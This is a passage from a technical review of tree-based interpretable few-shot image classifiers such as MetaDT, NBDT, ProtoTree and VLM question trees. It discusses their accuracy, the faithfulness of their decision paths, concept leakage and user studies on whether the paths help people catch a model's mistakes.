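| Accuracy of each node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 6 nodes | 8 nodes |
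|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 92% |

The cosine classifier, a flat classifier, reaches 84.5% accuracy with five images per class. To match it, a decision path of four nodes needs 95.9% accuracy at each node (0.845^(1/4)), and a path of six nodes needs 97.2%. Each node's task is usually easier than the flat classifier's, however, because it involves choosing between two branches rather than among five classes.

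Multiplying the node accuracies gives the exact accuracy of the path only when each node is measured on images that all the earlier nodes got right. Measuring each node on all images instead assumes that the nodes make mistakes independently. Mistakes tend to cluster, because a dark or blurred photograph is hard at every node. Suppose four nodes are each right for 95% of all images. The path is right for 95% of images if the nodes all fail on the same ones, and for 80% if no two nodes fail on the same image. Assuming independence gives 81%, which is close to the worst case.

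GPT-4o's results in MYOPIA allow a rough check. The number of questions per image is an average over all three VLMs:

| Dataset | Accuracy per question | Questions per image | Predicted by p^d | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 63.2% | 2.45 | 33% | 34.6% |
| MSCOCO | 89.3% | 6.32 | 49% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 3.37 | 69% | 76.0% |
| Traffic signs | 72.8% | 3.61 | 32% | 57.7% |

The formula works well for digits and MSCOCO but fails badly for traffic signs. Clustered mistakes may partly explain this, but the questions also differ widely in difficulty. GPT-4o gets 97.7% of the answers right at the root of the traffic-sign tree and 57.4% at the third question. The average of 72.8% gives a lot of weight to signs at the end of long paths, which can have up to 15 questions, while most photographs need only a few.

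### What soft descent can recover

Soft descent can make up for a wrong choice if the nodes further down have strong enough evidence. Take a tree with two levels of choices. Let r be the probability that the root gives to the correct branch, a the probability of the correct class within that branch, and b the probability of the best class within the wrong branch. The correct class wins if

r × a > (1 − r) × b, which is the same as r > b / (a + b)

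With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, soft descent picks the correct class whenever r is above 0.36, while greedy descent needs r above 0.5. With b = 0.9, soft descent also needs r above 0.5, so it corrects none of greedy descent's mistakes. If the root mistakes a malamute for a man-made thing, soft descent can therefore correct the mistake only when the malamute looks about equally unlike a bus and a vase, and not when it looks a lot like a bus.

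In the NBDT rows of the comparison above, greedy descent scores 4.1 points below the flat classifier and soft descent scores 0.8 points below it, so soft descent recovers four-fifths of the loss. That network learned from many images per class, though, and the benefit of soft descent for question trees is unknown.

### The cost of classifying an image

A tree of vectors adds little computation. In the five-class example, MetaDT compares the image with eight vectors instead of five. Its heaviest computation happens once per task, when it adjusts its network on the support images. HCEP's beam search slightly increases its running time.

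Question trees are more expensive than asking the VLM directly because each question requires a separate call. The MYOPIA trees average 2.5 to 6.3 calls per image, compared with one for the direct question. With GPT-4o, the tree is also less accurate than the direct question on all four datasets.

DeCoDe takes a lot of computation too. It makes one comparison per support image, so a task with five classes takes 5 comparisons with one image per class and 25 with five. These can run in parallel, whereas a tree's second question depends on the answer to the first. On one GPU, with 20 classes and one image each, DeCoDe took about 1.7 times as long as a single prompt. It also needs access to the VLM's logits, which some commercial services don't provide.

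With many classes, a tree needs far fewer calls than DeCoDe. A balanced tree needs about log₂ N yes-or-no questions for N classes. For the 90 classes in the MSCOCO tree, that is between six and seven questions, while DeCoDe would need 90 comparisons even with only one support image per class.

### Building the hierarchy

Unlike a flat classifier, MetaDT needs a class hierarchy. It takes one from WordNet without extra work and can use the same graph for every task whose classes the graph contains. Besides RadLex, Nguyen and colleagues list two specialist hierarchies, DERM12345 for skin lesions and iNaturalist for species.

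In other cases, someone has to build and check the tree. The MYOPIA procedure made 36 calls to a language model to produce 18 questions for 20 bird species. At the same rate of two calls per question, the 89 questions in the MSCOCO tree would take about 178 calls. This is little work if the classes stay the same, but in few-shot classification they often change from task to task, and each new set could need a new tree.

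The human review is harder to speed up. Two people and a separate language model checked the MYOPIA trees and found no structural errors or wrong labels. But the language model flagged the design of some questions, especially an eight-answer question about arrows on traffic signs. A reviewer who reads only the text may miss that a correct question is hard to answer from a photograph.

Some classes are in no taxonomy. The labels in the DeCoDe experiments include "Brick 2×2 Slope" and "engine part cooler square", which WordNet is unlikely to list. Without entries for them, MetaDT could not place them in its tree. DeCoDe needs only a picture of each class, and it recognised 94.5% of the hieroglyphs from one image per class and no names. A person could still build a question tree for Lego bricks without a taxonomy, by asking about slopes and counting studs.

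### Are the mistakes less severe?

A tree could make up for lower accuracy if its mistakes were less severe. Calling a malamute an African hunting dog seems better than calling it a school bus. Researchers usually measure severity by how far up the tree the lowest superclass containing both the true and the predicted class is. The malamute and the African hunting dog share the superclass "canine", one step up, while the malamute and the school bus share only the root.

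No such measurement exists for few-shot trees. The accuracy figures for MetaDT and MYOPIA count every mistake equally, and HCEP's precision and recall combine correct and incorrect predictions. A fair test would also need the same measurement for a flat classifier, whose mistakes may be just as mild, because similar animals tend to have similar features.

The MYOPIA results give some reason to doubt that greedy descent produces mild mistakes, which it does only if most wrong turns happen near the leaves. On traffic signs, the reported accuracies at the first five levels imply that the three VLMs together made about 1,300 wrong turns. About 27% were at the root and 38% at the second question, so about two-thirds of these mistakes put the sign in the wrong broad group.

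Distance in a tree is also only a rough guide to how harmful a mistake is. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one can be close together in the tree, but confusing them is far worse than mistaking either for a vase.

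## Whether the path shows what the model computed

The decision path "entity, animal, canine, malamute" is a faithful explanation of a MetaDT prediction only if two conditions hold. First, malamute's score must come from the choices at those nodes. This is always true, because MetaDT computes the score by multiplying the branch probabilities along the path. Second, each node must test for what its label names, so that the branch to "canine" responds to canines. MetaDT's design doesn't guarantee this second condition.

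### What a node labelled "canine" tests

In MetaDT, the classifier compares the "canine" vector with the image's features, and people can't interpret either. The word "canine" affects that vector only through its word vector. When Zhang and colleagues replaced all the word vectors with arbitrary codes, accuracy fell by only about two points. The tree with arbitrary codes would still display the same labels, so good accuracy is weak evidence that the labels describe what the model computed.

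The result doesn't show that the labels are wrong, either. Even without word vectors, MetaDT adjusts the "canine" vector using photographs of two canines, a malamute and an African hunting dog. But the adjustment only trains the node to separate these two photographs from the lion's. If both dogs are standing on snow and the lion on dry grass, the node could separate them by the snow rather than by the shape of the muzzle, and might then send a lion in a snowy zoo to "canine". Training on many practice tasks should make this less likely, at least for superclasses that appeared in those tasks.

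Retraining MetaDT with shuffled superclasses and comparing the accuracy would show how much the groups matter. In the five-class example tree, "man-made thing" has two classes, and "animal" has one class plus a pair under "canine". Five classes fit this shape in 10 × 3 = 30 ways, and only one of them is WordNet's. A shuffled tree might put lion and vase under "canine".

If the shuffled trees did about as well, the network could evidently fit almost any grouping to the features, and the superclass labels would explain very little. If they did much worse, the WordNet groups would have to match something in the features, though not necessarily what the labels name. The split between animals and man-made things, for example, could reflect differences in background, since the two tend to be photographed in different settings.

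Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't include this control. Wan and colleagues made a milder change to NBDT, replacing its clustered tree with WordNet's, which lowered accuracy by three to four points. This suggests that an NBDT, at least, can't fit every grouping equally well.

### When the winning path goes against the root

Soft descent can produce a path that includes a choice the tree did not favour. Suppose the root gives branch A a probability of 0.55 and branch B 0.45, and each branch has two classes:

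| Class | Branch probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.55 × 0.5 | 0.275 |
| A2 | 0.55 × 0.5 | 0.275 |
| B1 | 0.45 × 0.9 | 0.405 |
| B2 | 0.45 × 0.1 | 0.045 |

B1 wins, and the displayed path is root, B, B1. A user would naturally conclude that the root chose B, although it preferred A.

The prediction itself may be sensible. If the probabilities are right, A is the most likely superclass and B1 is the most likely class. The path reports B1 without showing that it falls outside the most likely superclass.

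The hidden disagreement can be much larger than in this example. With five classes, the scores add up to 1, so the winner scores at least 0.2. Its score is the product of the branch probabilities on its path, so each of those is also at least 0.2, but one can be close to that minimum. Suppose the root gives 0.21 to a branch with a single class and 0.79 to a branch with four equally likely classes. Each of the four scores just under 0.20, so the single class wins, even though the root gave the other branch almost four times the probability. With 20 classes, the minimum is 0.05.

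Displaying the probability at each node would solve this problem. It is also easy to count how often the problem occurs. In a tree with one leaf per class, like MetaDT's, the winning path takes a less probable branch at some node exactly when greedy descent and soft descent predict different classes.

### Concept scores that contain more than the concept

Concept leakage can also make a label misleading. Researchers have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which predict the class from an image's scores on named concepts.

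Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They used images of handwritten digits, with no 4s or 5s and equal numbers of odd and even digits. One network scored each image on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network predicted from these two scores alone whether the digit was odd or even. The true answer to both concepts was always no, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

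A concept's score reflects how close an image comes to having the concept, as well as whether it has it. For example, a 9 may get a slightly higher score for "is a 4" than a 0 does, and the second network can use that difference.

In another experiment, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive. The model had named concepts for only two of them. When those two agree, which is half the time, they settle the answer. Otherwise it depends on the third number. The best possible accuracy from the two concepts is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. A model that learned the concepts and the final answer together exceeded 90%, so its two concept scores must have contained information about the third number.

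Rounding each score to yes or no reduces leakage but doesn't always remove it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy was high with the original scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones. However, Mahinpei and colleagues created 100 meaningless concepts by dividing images at random, and used them to predict whether a number was odd or even. Accuracy was 92.4% with scores and 78.3% with yes-or-no values. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) still calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of learning concepts from labels.

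Leakage can affect decision trees too. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured it separately for each path:

1. They grow a tree from yes-or-no concepts until it can't usefully split the images any further.
2. At each leaf, they try to grow a further tree that can also use the scores of the concepts already on the path.
3. If the further tree finds a split, it is using information that the yes-or-no answers lack. The information gain of the split measures the leakage.

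They tried this on the digits 6, 8 and 9, described by their length, thickness and width. On the path with the largest leak, the original tree classified 44.9% of the images correctly. Using the scores raised this to 57.7%, or to 80.7% when the network that produced the scores had also been trained to predict the digit.

On the CUB bird photographs, a tree with 45 attributes couldn't distinguish red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones. The extended tree separated them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%. A user would take this as a statement about the breast, but the network might be less certain about the breast because of something else, such as the colour of the head. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also found that leakage decreases as the set of concepts becomes more complete, which is a concern for small trees with few concepts.

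MetaDT only multiplies its branch probabilities, so no second network can learn to exploit them. HCEP is more exposed to this risk because its final classifier is trained on the concept coefficients.

### Parts that look alike only to the network

In ProtoTree, the label is a picture of a learned part, and a match is supposed to mean that the new photograph contains something similar. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced ProtoPNet, found that the patches closest to a learned part generally show the same thing, such as the head of a black-footed albatross.

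This similarity is easy to break. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, added noise to bird photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to see. In one example, ProtoPNet matched a picture of a head to the bird's head before the noise was added and to its stomach afterwards, but still named the right species.

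They then tried to move any one of the five best-matching parts in each of 200 photographs. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced the success rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

Noise like this would not occur by accident, so a second experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is more relevant to ordinary use. They applied strong JPEG compression to the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species, left those of the other 100 species alone, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. Its accuracy was 80% to 82% when the test photographs had the same compression as in training, and 45% to 50% when none were compressed. The network had learned to use the traces of compression, but the explanations showed only parts of birds. Compressing training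 photographs at random largely fixed the accuracy problem, giving 75% to 78% on both versions of the test set.

Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test ProtoTree, which also measures distances between learned parts and image patches. An error might do more damage in ProtoTree than in ProtoPNet, because a single changed distance can send an image down the wrong branch of the tree, while ProtoPNet adds up the scores of many parts.

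Few-shot tasks are especially vulnerable to differences like compression. If the only malamute photograph is a heavily compressed image from a web page and the other four photographs come from a good camera, a classifier can perfectly separate the malamute from the other four by compression alone.

### Choices that the answer did not need

Even when every label is accurate, a path can include choices that made no difference to the prediction. For example, a small tree might first separate outdoor from indoor photographs, then check for wheels on both branches and label anything with wheels a bus. The path "outdoors, has wheels, bus" suggests two reasons, but the wheels are enough, since an indoor photograph with wheels would get the same answer.

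Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) study this problem formally in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. They look for a smallest set of conditions on the path that guarantees the answer whatever the values of the other features. In one of their examples, a path tests five yes-or-no features, but two of them are enough to guarantee the answer, so 60% of the path is redundant. The tree came from software designed to produce small, interpretable trees.

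Even the smallest possible decision tree for a problem can provably have paths far longer than the explanation requires. Redundant conditions also appear in trees from textbooks and in trees grown by several standard algorithms. A doctor reading such a path might pay attention to a symptom that had no bearing on the diagnosis. A program can find and remove the redundant conditions almost instantly.

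This kind of redundancy can occur only if at least two leaves have the same answer. MetaDT has one leaf per class, so with greedy descent, changing any choice on the path would change the class. ProtoTree can have several leaves for one species, so its paths may contain unnecessary steps.

With soft descent, a choice can be unnecessary even if each class has one leaf. In the example with branches A and B, suppose we replace the root's scores with 0.5 for each branch. B1 then scores 0.45, and A1 and A2 score 0.25 each. B1 wins by a larger margin than before, so the root's evidence counted against B1, even though the path lists the root's choice as a step towards it.

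### A tree attached to a finished model

A tree added to an existing classifier does not produce the classifier's score. Yang and Wang (2024) add trees this way in *Language Model as Visual Explainer*. A language model writes a tree of attributes for each class, so the tree for "dog" might include a tail and then a furry tail. An image search or image generator supplies pictures of each attribute, and the classifier turns them into feature vectors. For a new photograph, the classifier first picks the class. The system then finds the attributes in that class's tree whose pictures have features most similar to the photograph's, and displays the paths to them.

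Deleting the tree would not change any prediction, though the tree may still describe the features well. When the classifier mistook a great white shark for a killer whale, the explanation included fins, which both animals have, and tail flukes, which the shark doesn't have. The explanation is a useful clue to the mistake, but it doesn't establish that the flukes caused it.

Yang and Wang do test faithfulness. Their score is the average distance between an image's features and the attributes in its explanation, and lower is better. However, their method repeatedly revises the trees to reduce this same distance. Revision improved the score from −0.82 to −1.33 with one network on CIFAR-10, but the attributes could be close to the image's features without having influenced the prediction. *This Looks Like That* similarly calls explanations "not always faithful" when they are based on learned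 parts that play no role in a model's computation.

### Contributions that add up

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds the explanation into the classifier instead. It shows exactly how much each visual concept contributed to a prediction, which a path of superclasses does not, but it is neither a tree nor a few-shot method. It learns thousands of concepts from unlabelled images, and their contributions add up exactly to the score of each class. In one example, the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Each concept's strength is also an exact sum over the pixels of the photograph, so its heatmap isn't an approximation. On ImageNet, adding the concepts lowers the networks' accuracy by less than three points.

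Even when the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the score, we can't use them to predict the score without a given concept, because the weights in the sum depend on which concepts are present. If two concepts contribute 4 and 6 to a score of 10, removing the first won't necessarily leave 6. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore deleted concepts in order of their contribution and measured how quickly the score fell. It fell faster than when they ranked the concepts with earlier methods, so the contributions are a good guide to which concepts matter to the score.

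The deletion test also showed that removing only a few concepts made one network's accuracy collapse, because those concepts contributed to every prediction. This can be easy to miss in a single explanation. The concepts were important to the computation but couldn't explain why the network classified an image as a school bus rather than a vase.

FaCT's concepts also have no names at first. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues interpret one as limbs, while an automatic naming method that uses CLIP labeled it "flexible". Much as in MetaDT, the label can therefore be a guess even when the arithmetic is exact.

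### Tests for a few-shot tree

A developer could check most of these problems without a new theory. The tests below are for MetaDT, but similar ones would work for other trees.

Researchers can test which choices mattered by editing one node at a time, giving all of its branches the same probability and recomputing the scores. If the answer stays the same, the choice wasn't needed, and the explanation could leave it out or mark it as unnecessary. This test takes almost no computation, because the other probabilities don't change.

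Masking parts of the photograph can show which part a node uses. A tester can cover the malamute with a grey rectangle, then cover an equally large area of grass instead, and compare the probability of "canine". If it falls from 0.90 to 0.85 with the dog covered and to 0.40 with the grass covered, the node is mostly responding to the grass. A grey rectangle is unusual in a photograph and could itself affect the features, so the test is worth repeating with a blurred area or a different background.

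The labels need two tests. The first, the control with shuffled superclasses, shows whether the groups fit the features better than arbitrary groups do. The second uses classes from outside the task. If the animal node separates canines from lions by traits distinctive of canines, it should send wolves and foxes to "canine" and tigers to "lion". Using photographs with similar backgrounds would make this test stricter. Wan and colleagues tested NBDT's root in a similar way.

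A final test is to repeat the task with other support images. Five photographs of each of five classes give 5⁵ = 3,125 one-shot support sets, and a random hundred of them would be plenty. The test compares the probabilities at the nodes, because the path changes only when the predicted class does. If the probability of "canine" for the same query photograph ranges from 0.3 to 0.95 depending on the support set, the label describes the node much less well than the particular support photographs do.

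A developer can't run this last test on the new classes, because each has only one photograph. But the base classes have many images, so the developer could hold some images out of training and use them to estimate how much the node probabilities usually vary.

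## Whether paths help people check a model

People who check an image classifier need explanations that are faithful and also help them notice mistakes. In a user study of ProtoTree, the explanations led people to accept wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Two general arXiv searches for user studies since 2025 found none with few-shot classifiers, so the evidence here comes from classifiers trained on many more images.

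### What a checker might want to do

People checking a model usually want to know whether a single prediction is right. A path helps if one of its steps is plainly false, such as "man-made" for a photograph of a dog. It helps less when only the last step is wrong, as with the malamute that MetaDT classified as an African hunting dog. To reject that step, a person must be able to tell the two animals apart, and someone who can do that could reject the prediction without the path.

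A developer who knows that an answer is wrong can use the path to find the step where the error arose, and the probabilities at the nodes to see whether the choice there was close.

Predicting how the model will classify the next image is harder, because that requires a general rule, and a path only describes how the model classified one image. From the path "entity, animal, canine, malamute", a reader can't tell whether the model would recognise a malamute on snow.

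Someone checking a model may also want to correct an answer or fix the model. Each choice in the path is an obvious place to intervene, because changing it can change the answer.

### HIVE: can people spot ProtoTree's mistakes?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. They tested ProtoTree, ProtoPNet and two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM produces a heatmap for an ordinary network's prediction, while BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and shows that evidence as a heatmap. The results below are for bird photographs. The researchers hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on knowing the birds.

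In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right:

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Suppose a ProtoTree is right for 82% of birds, as in the original experiments, and people accept its predictions at these rates. Then 83% of the predictions they accept will be right, but so will 81% of those they reject, which makes their judgement almost useless for picking out the mistakes.

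Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The acceptance rates fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. People might accept most of a computer's answers even without explanations.

The second task had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For most methods, participants compared four predictions and their explanations and picked the one they thought was right. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, they succeeded 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 45.6% with BagNet. On misclassified photographs, where a checker most needs help, accuracy fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

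This task was adapted for ProtoTree because its full tree, with 511 decision nodes and up to ten steps, overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Participants saw the path down to the last two choices and made those choices themselves by judging whether each learned part was present in the photograph. They reached the correct leaf, out of four, 33.8% of the time. If they were equally good at both choices and their errors were independent, they made each choice correctly about 58% of the time (√0.338), compared with 50% for guessing.

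The participants understood decision trees, since they scored 86.5% on questions about a simple one, but they seem to have had trouble with the image parts. Their ratings of how similar a part was to the photograph barely correlated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06), so a match that decided the path often didn't look like a match to them.

Another version asked participants to pick the first step they disagreed with on the path. Accuracy was 52.8%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The score apparently measures whether participants recognised a wrong prediction, not how often they found the right step.

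*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in HIVE must give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities without seeing the similarity values that the models use. Participants might do better with ProtoTree if they could see those values. They were also not bird experts, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is far from real use.

Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 points more accurate in low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, or 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones, such as driving. MetaDT's loss of about one point with five images per class is well below both thresholds, while GPT-4o's loss of 11.9 points with a question tree on CIFAR-10 exceeds both.

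### Surveys by the designers of NBDT

Wan and colleagues report better results for their own system, NBDT, in surveys they ran. They used models trained on CIFAR-10 and compared decision paths with heatmaps.

In the first survey, respondents saw three images and had to say which one the model had misclassified. One version showed heatmaps and class probabilities. The other showed the path and its probabilities, but left out the last step because it would have named the class. People found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses with paths and 87 of 600 with heatmaps.

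Wan and colleagues describe the path version as nearly three times better than the heatmap version. But random guessing would find the mistake about 200 times in 600, so the path version beat guessing by only six percentage points, and the heatmap version did much worse than guessing. Wan and colleagues don't explain why. Something in the heatmap version may have steered people away from the right image, which makes it a poor baseline.

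People missed many mistakes even with the paths, partly because the survey didn't show the last choice, where about 37% of NBDT's errors occur. If the survey images had the same share of these errors and people guessed on them, they found about 43% of the remaining errors, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

The second survey used images so blurred that people classified only 27.2% correctly on their own. Respondents then saw two conflicting predictions, one from the ordinary network, explained with a heatmap, and one from NBDT, explained with a path. Each model was right for 30% of the images, and both were wrong for the other 40%. Respondents' accuracy rose to 42.5%, but no group saw the predictions without explanations, so the gain may come from the predictions alone.

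Of the 600 responses, 312 agreed with NBDT and 167 with the ordinary network, although the two models were right equally often. The path therefore made NBDT more persuasive without making it more reliable. Wan and colleagues present the higher agreement as an improvement in trust.

The third survey raises the same concern. Respondents saw a heatmap and a path for the same prediction and were asked which "expert" they trusted more. Among the 374 who chose one, 65.9% chose the path. For misclassified images, the share was 73.5%. Someone checking the model would want an explanation to be less convincing when the prediction is wrong.

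The probabilities along a path may be more useful than the names. Wan and colleagues ranked ImageNet photographs by how much the uncertainty varied between the nodes on their paths. Half of the highest-ranked photographs they show contain something ambiguous, such as two objects that could each be the answer. A program could use this measure to pick out photographs for a person to check.

### Discovering what a model relies on

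To predict a model's mistakes, a person checking it needs to know which features it uses. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could identify these features, using computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. The animals differ in leg position, but the researchers also made colour a clue to the species, and the trained network used it. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network's answers.

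The first group saw only 50 pictures, sorted by the network's answer and how certain it was. The second saw concept explanations, rows of pictures with highlighted regions that the network treated as similar. The third saw counterfactuals, pictures altered step by step until the network's answer changed. The researchers analysed answers from 192 of the 240 participants. Guessing would be right half the time.

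| Explanation | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures only | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% |

People did far better by comparing pictures with predictions than by studying the concepts. Four out of five people who studied the concepts wrongly thought the background mattered. Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted pictures overall, though they helped people notice the colour.

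The pictures were especially hard for concept explanations because colour and shape occupy the same place, so highlighting the whole animal can't show which of them matters. Sixt and colleagues had predicted that concepts would do worse for this reason. The result doesn't mean that all concept explanations fail, but a path of superclasses such as "animal, canine" has the same weakness, since it doesn't mention colour either.

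Concept explanations did better in a study by Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, who tested their own method on 465 people. Their method blurs regions of an image to find those that support the features behind a prediction. Participants studied a classifier's answers with or without explanations, then predicted its answers for new images without any help. They did this in three rounds:

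| Classifier | No explanation | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68.2% | 85.3% |
| Otter or beaver | 89.0% | 98.1% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 85.7% | 83.8% |

For the husky classifier, which tested whether people could detect a bias, the gain was large and statistically significant. For otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report significant gains over two earlier concept methods, but not over no explanation. None of the explanation methods helped with the foxes.

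People can recognise a model's concepts and still miss its errors. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people to match a concept highlighted in a photograph to one of five candidates. People chose correctly 72.1% of the time with the researchers' own method and 58.5% with the best earlier method, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. The study did not ask them to judge the model's predictions.

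Bad explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes similar studies in which incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts. In one study, on architectural styles, people also did worse when they later worked alone. A tree whose node labels don't match what the nodes test could therefore leave people who check the classifier worse off than if they had no explanation.

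### Correcting a concept

The best evidence on correction by hand comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). They tested a classifier that detects six visual concepts, such as "striped chest", and uses them to tell two sparrow species apart. Some participants could change a detected concept and see the new prediction. In Zarei and Komeili's experiment with attributes, by contrast, a program that knew the true values made the corrections.

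The 342 participants each classified ten photographs. The model was right about eight of them.

| Help from the model | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Prediction | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts they could change | 83% |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the prediction. The model alone would have scored 80%.

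People changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts but only 5% of the correctly detected ones. Their accuracy was 88% on photographs where they changed at least one concept and 79% on the others. This difference may overstate the benefit of intervening, because people chose when to intervene and may have done so on photographs where the concepts were easier to see.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the prediction, but this may be because the people who used the feature were more motivated. Even they classified only 65% of the photographs correctly when the model was wrong.

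The conditions were favourable, with two species and six concepts. Bogani and colleagues also picked photographs in which all the concepts were clearly visible. In a second study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure". Participants again mostly changed wrongly detected concepts, but accuracy was 82% when they intervened and 83% when they didn't.

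The sparrow model resembles a few-shot classifier in that its step from concepts to species learned from only 51 photographs, while its concept detectors learned from over 28,000 labels. A few-shot tree with named attributes at its nodes would also learn the attributes from plentiful data and the new classes from a few images, so correction might work similarly there.

### Correcting a node

None of these experiments measured what happens when people correct a mistake in a tree. HIVE's experiment with ProtoTree comes closest, because participants made the last two choices themselves. The tree had classified all of those photographs correctly, but the participants' choices led to the right species only 33.8% of the time. People who overrule ProtoTree may therefore make correct paths wrong, though the experiment doesn't show how often they would fix wrong ones.

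Superclasses should be easier to correct than image parts. If the root gives "man-made" 0.7 for the malamute half hidden behind a van, school bus scores higher than malamute, 0.42 to 0.24. A user who can see a dog but doesn't know the breed can still set "animal" to 1, which raises malamute's score to 0.81.

The same kind of correction doesn't help at the canine node, where choosing "malamute" instead of "African hunting dog" amounts to typing in the right answer. Correction by hand is useful only when the user knows the answer to an early choice and the model can work out the rest.

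With greedy descent, correcting the first wrong choice may not be enough, because the model has not yet evaluated the nodes on the other branch and may make mistakes there. If a question tree gets the first of six questions wrong and answers each later one correctly 90% of the time, correcting the first answer gives the right class in 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of cases. A truthful correction can also lead to the wrong class if the question is bad, like the one about antlers that sends female deer to "horse".

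Such a question needs to be corrected in the tree itself, so that the fix applies to every later image. If someone corrects only one path, the model doesn't change and may make the same mistake on the next photograph.

To repair MetaDT for a whole task, a user could replace a misleading support photograph and adjust the network again. This might also change choices that were right before, so the user would need to recheck some earlier predictions.

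### A new tree for every task

With practice, people get better at predicting a model's answers. In the husky study, participants who learned with VisionLogic's explanations scored 74.8% in the first round and 90.0% in the second. Both rounds used the same classifier, which had only two possible answers.

A person checking a few-shot classifier may never see the same tree twice. The 20 test classes of miniImageNet can form 15,504 different sets of five. Even with the same five classes, a one-shot tree depends on which photograph represents each class, and miniImageNet has 600 photographs per class. Many of these trees may include a node named "canine", but MetaDT recomputes the node's vector for each task, so a person who has learned to trust that node in one task can't assume it will work as well in the next.

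HCEP's hierarchy and a question tree both stay the same as long as the classes do, so either would give people more chance to learn where the classifier tends to fail.

On the other hand, few-shot tasks have very little training data to inspect. A person can look through five or even 25 support photographs in a minute, whereas ProtoTree learned to classify birds from 5,994. They might notice that the malamute is the only animal on grass, or that one photograph has the wrong label. This inspection works just as well for a cosine classifier. A path can narrow the search, since an uncertain choice at "canine" points to the photographs of the two dogs. However, the two highest scores of a flat classifier would often point to the same photographs.

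A user could also check the classifier without a tree, using sorted pictures like those in the study by Sixt and colleagues. They could run the few-shot classifier on 50 unlabelled photographs, sort them by predicted class, and look for patterns such as grass in every photograph labelled a malamute. If the objects are so rare that there are no other photographs, a user with five images per class can instead leave out one support photograph at a time and see how the classifier labels it, which gives 25 predictions with known answers. This doesn't work with one image per class, because leaving out a photograph removes the only example of its class.

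A study of decision paths from few-shot classifiers would need to show every participant the support photographs. Alongside them, one group could see only the prediction, another the prediction and its probabilities, and a third the full path. Each person should check predictions from several tasks with different classes, including some predictions that are wrong. Without the first two groups, researchers could credit the path with helping people find mistakes they would have found anyway by looking at the photographs or noticing a low probability.
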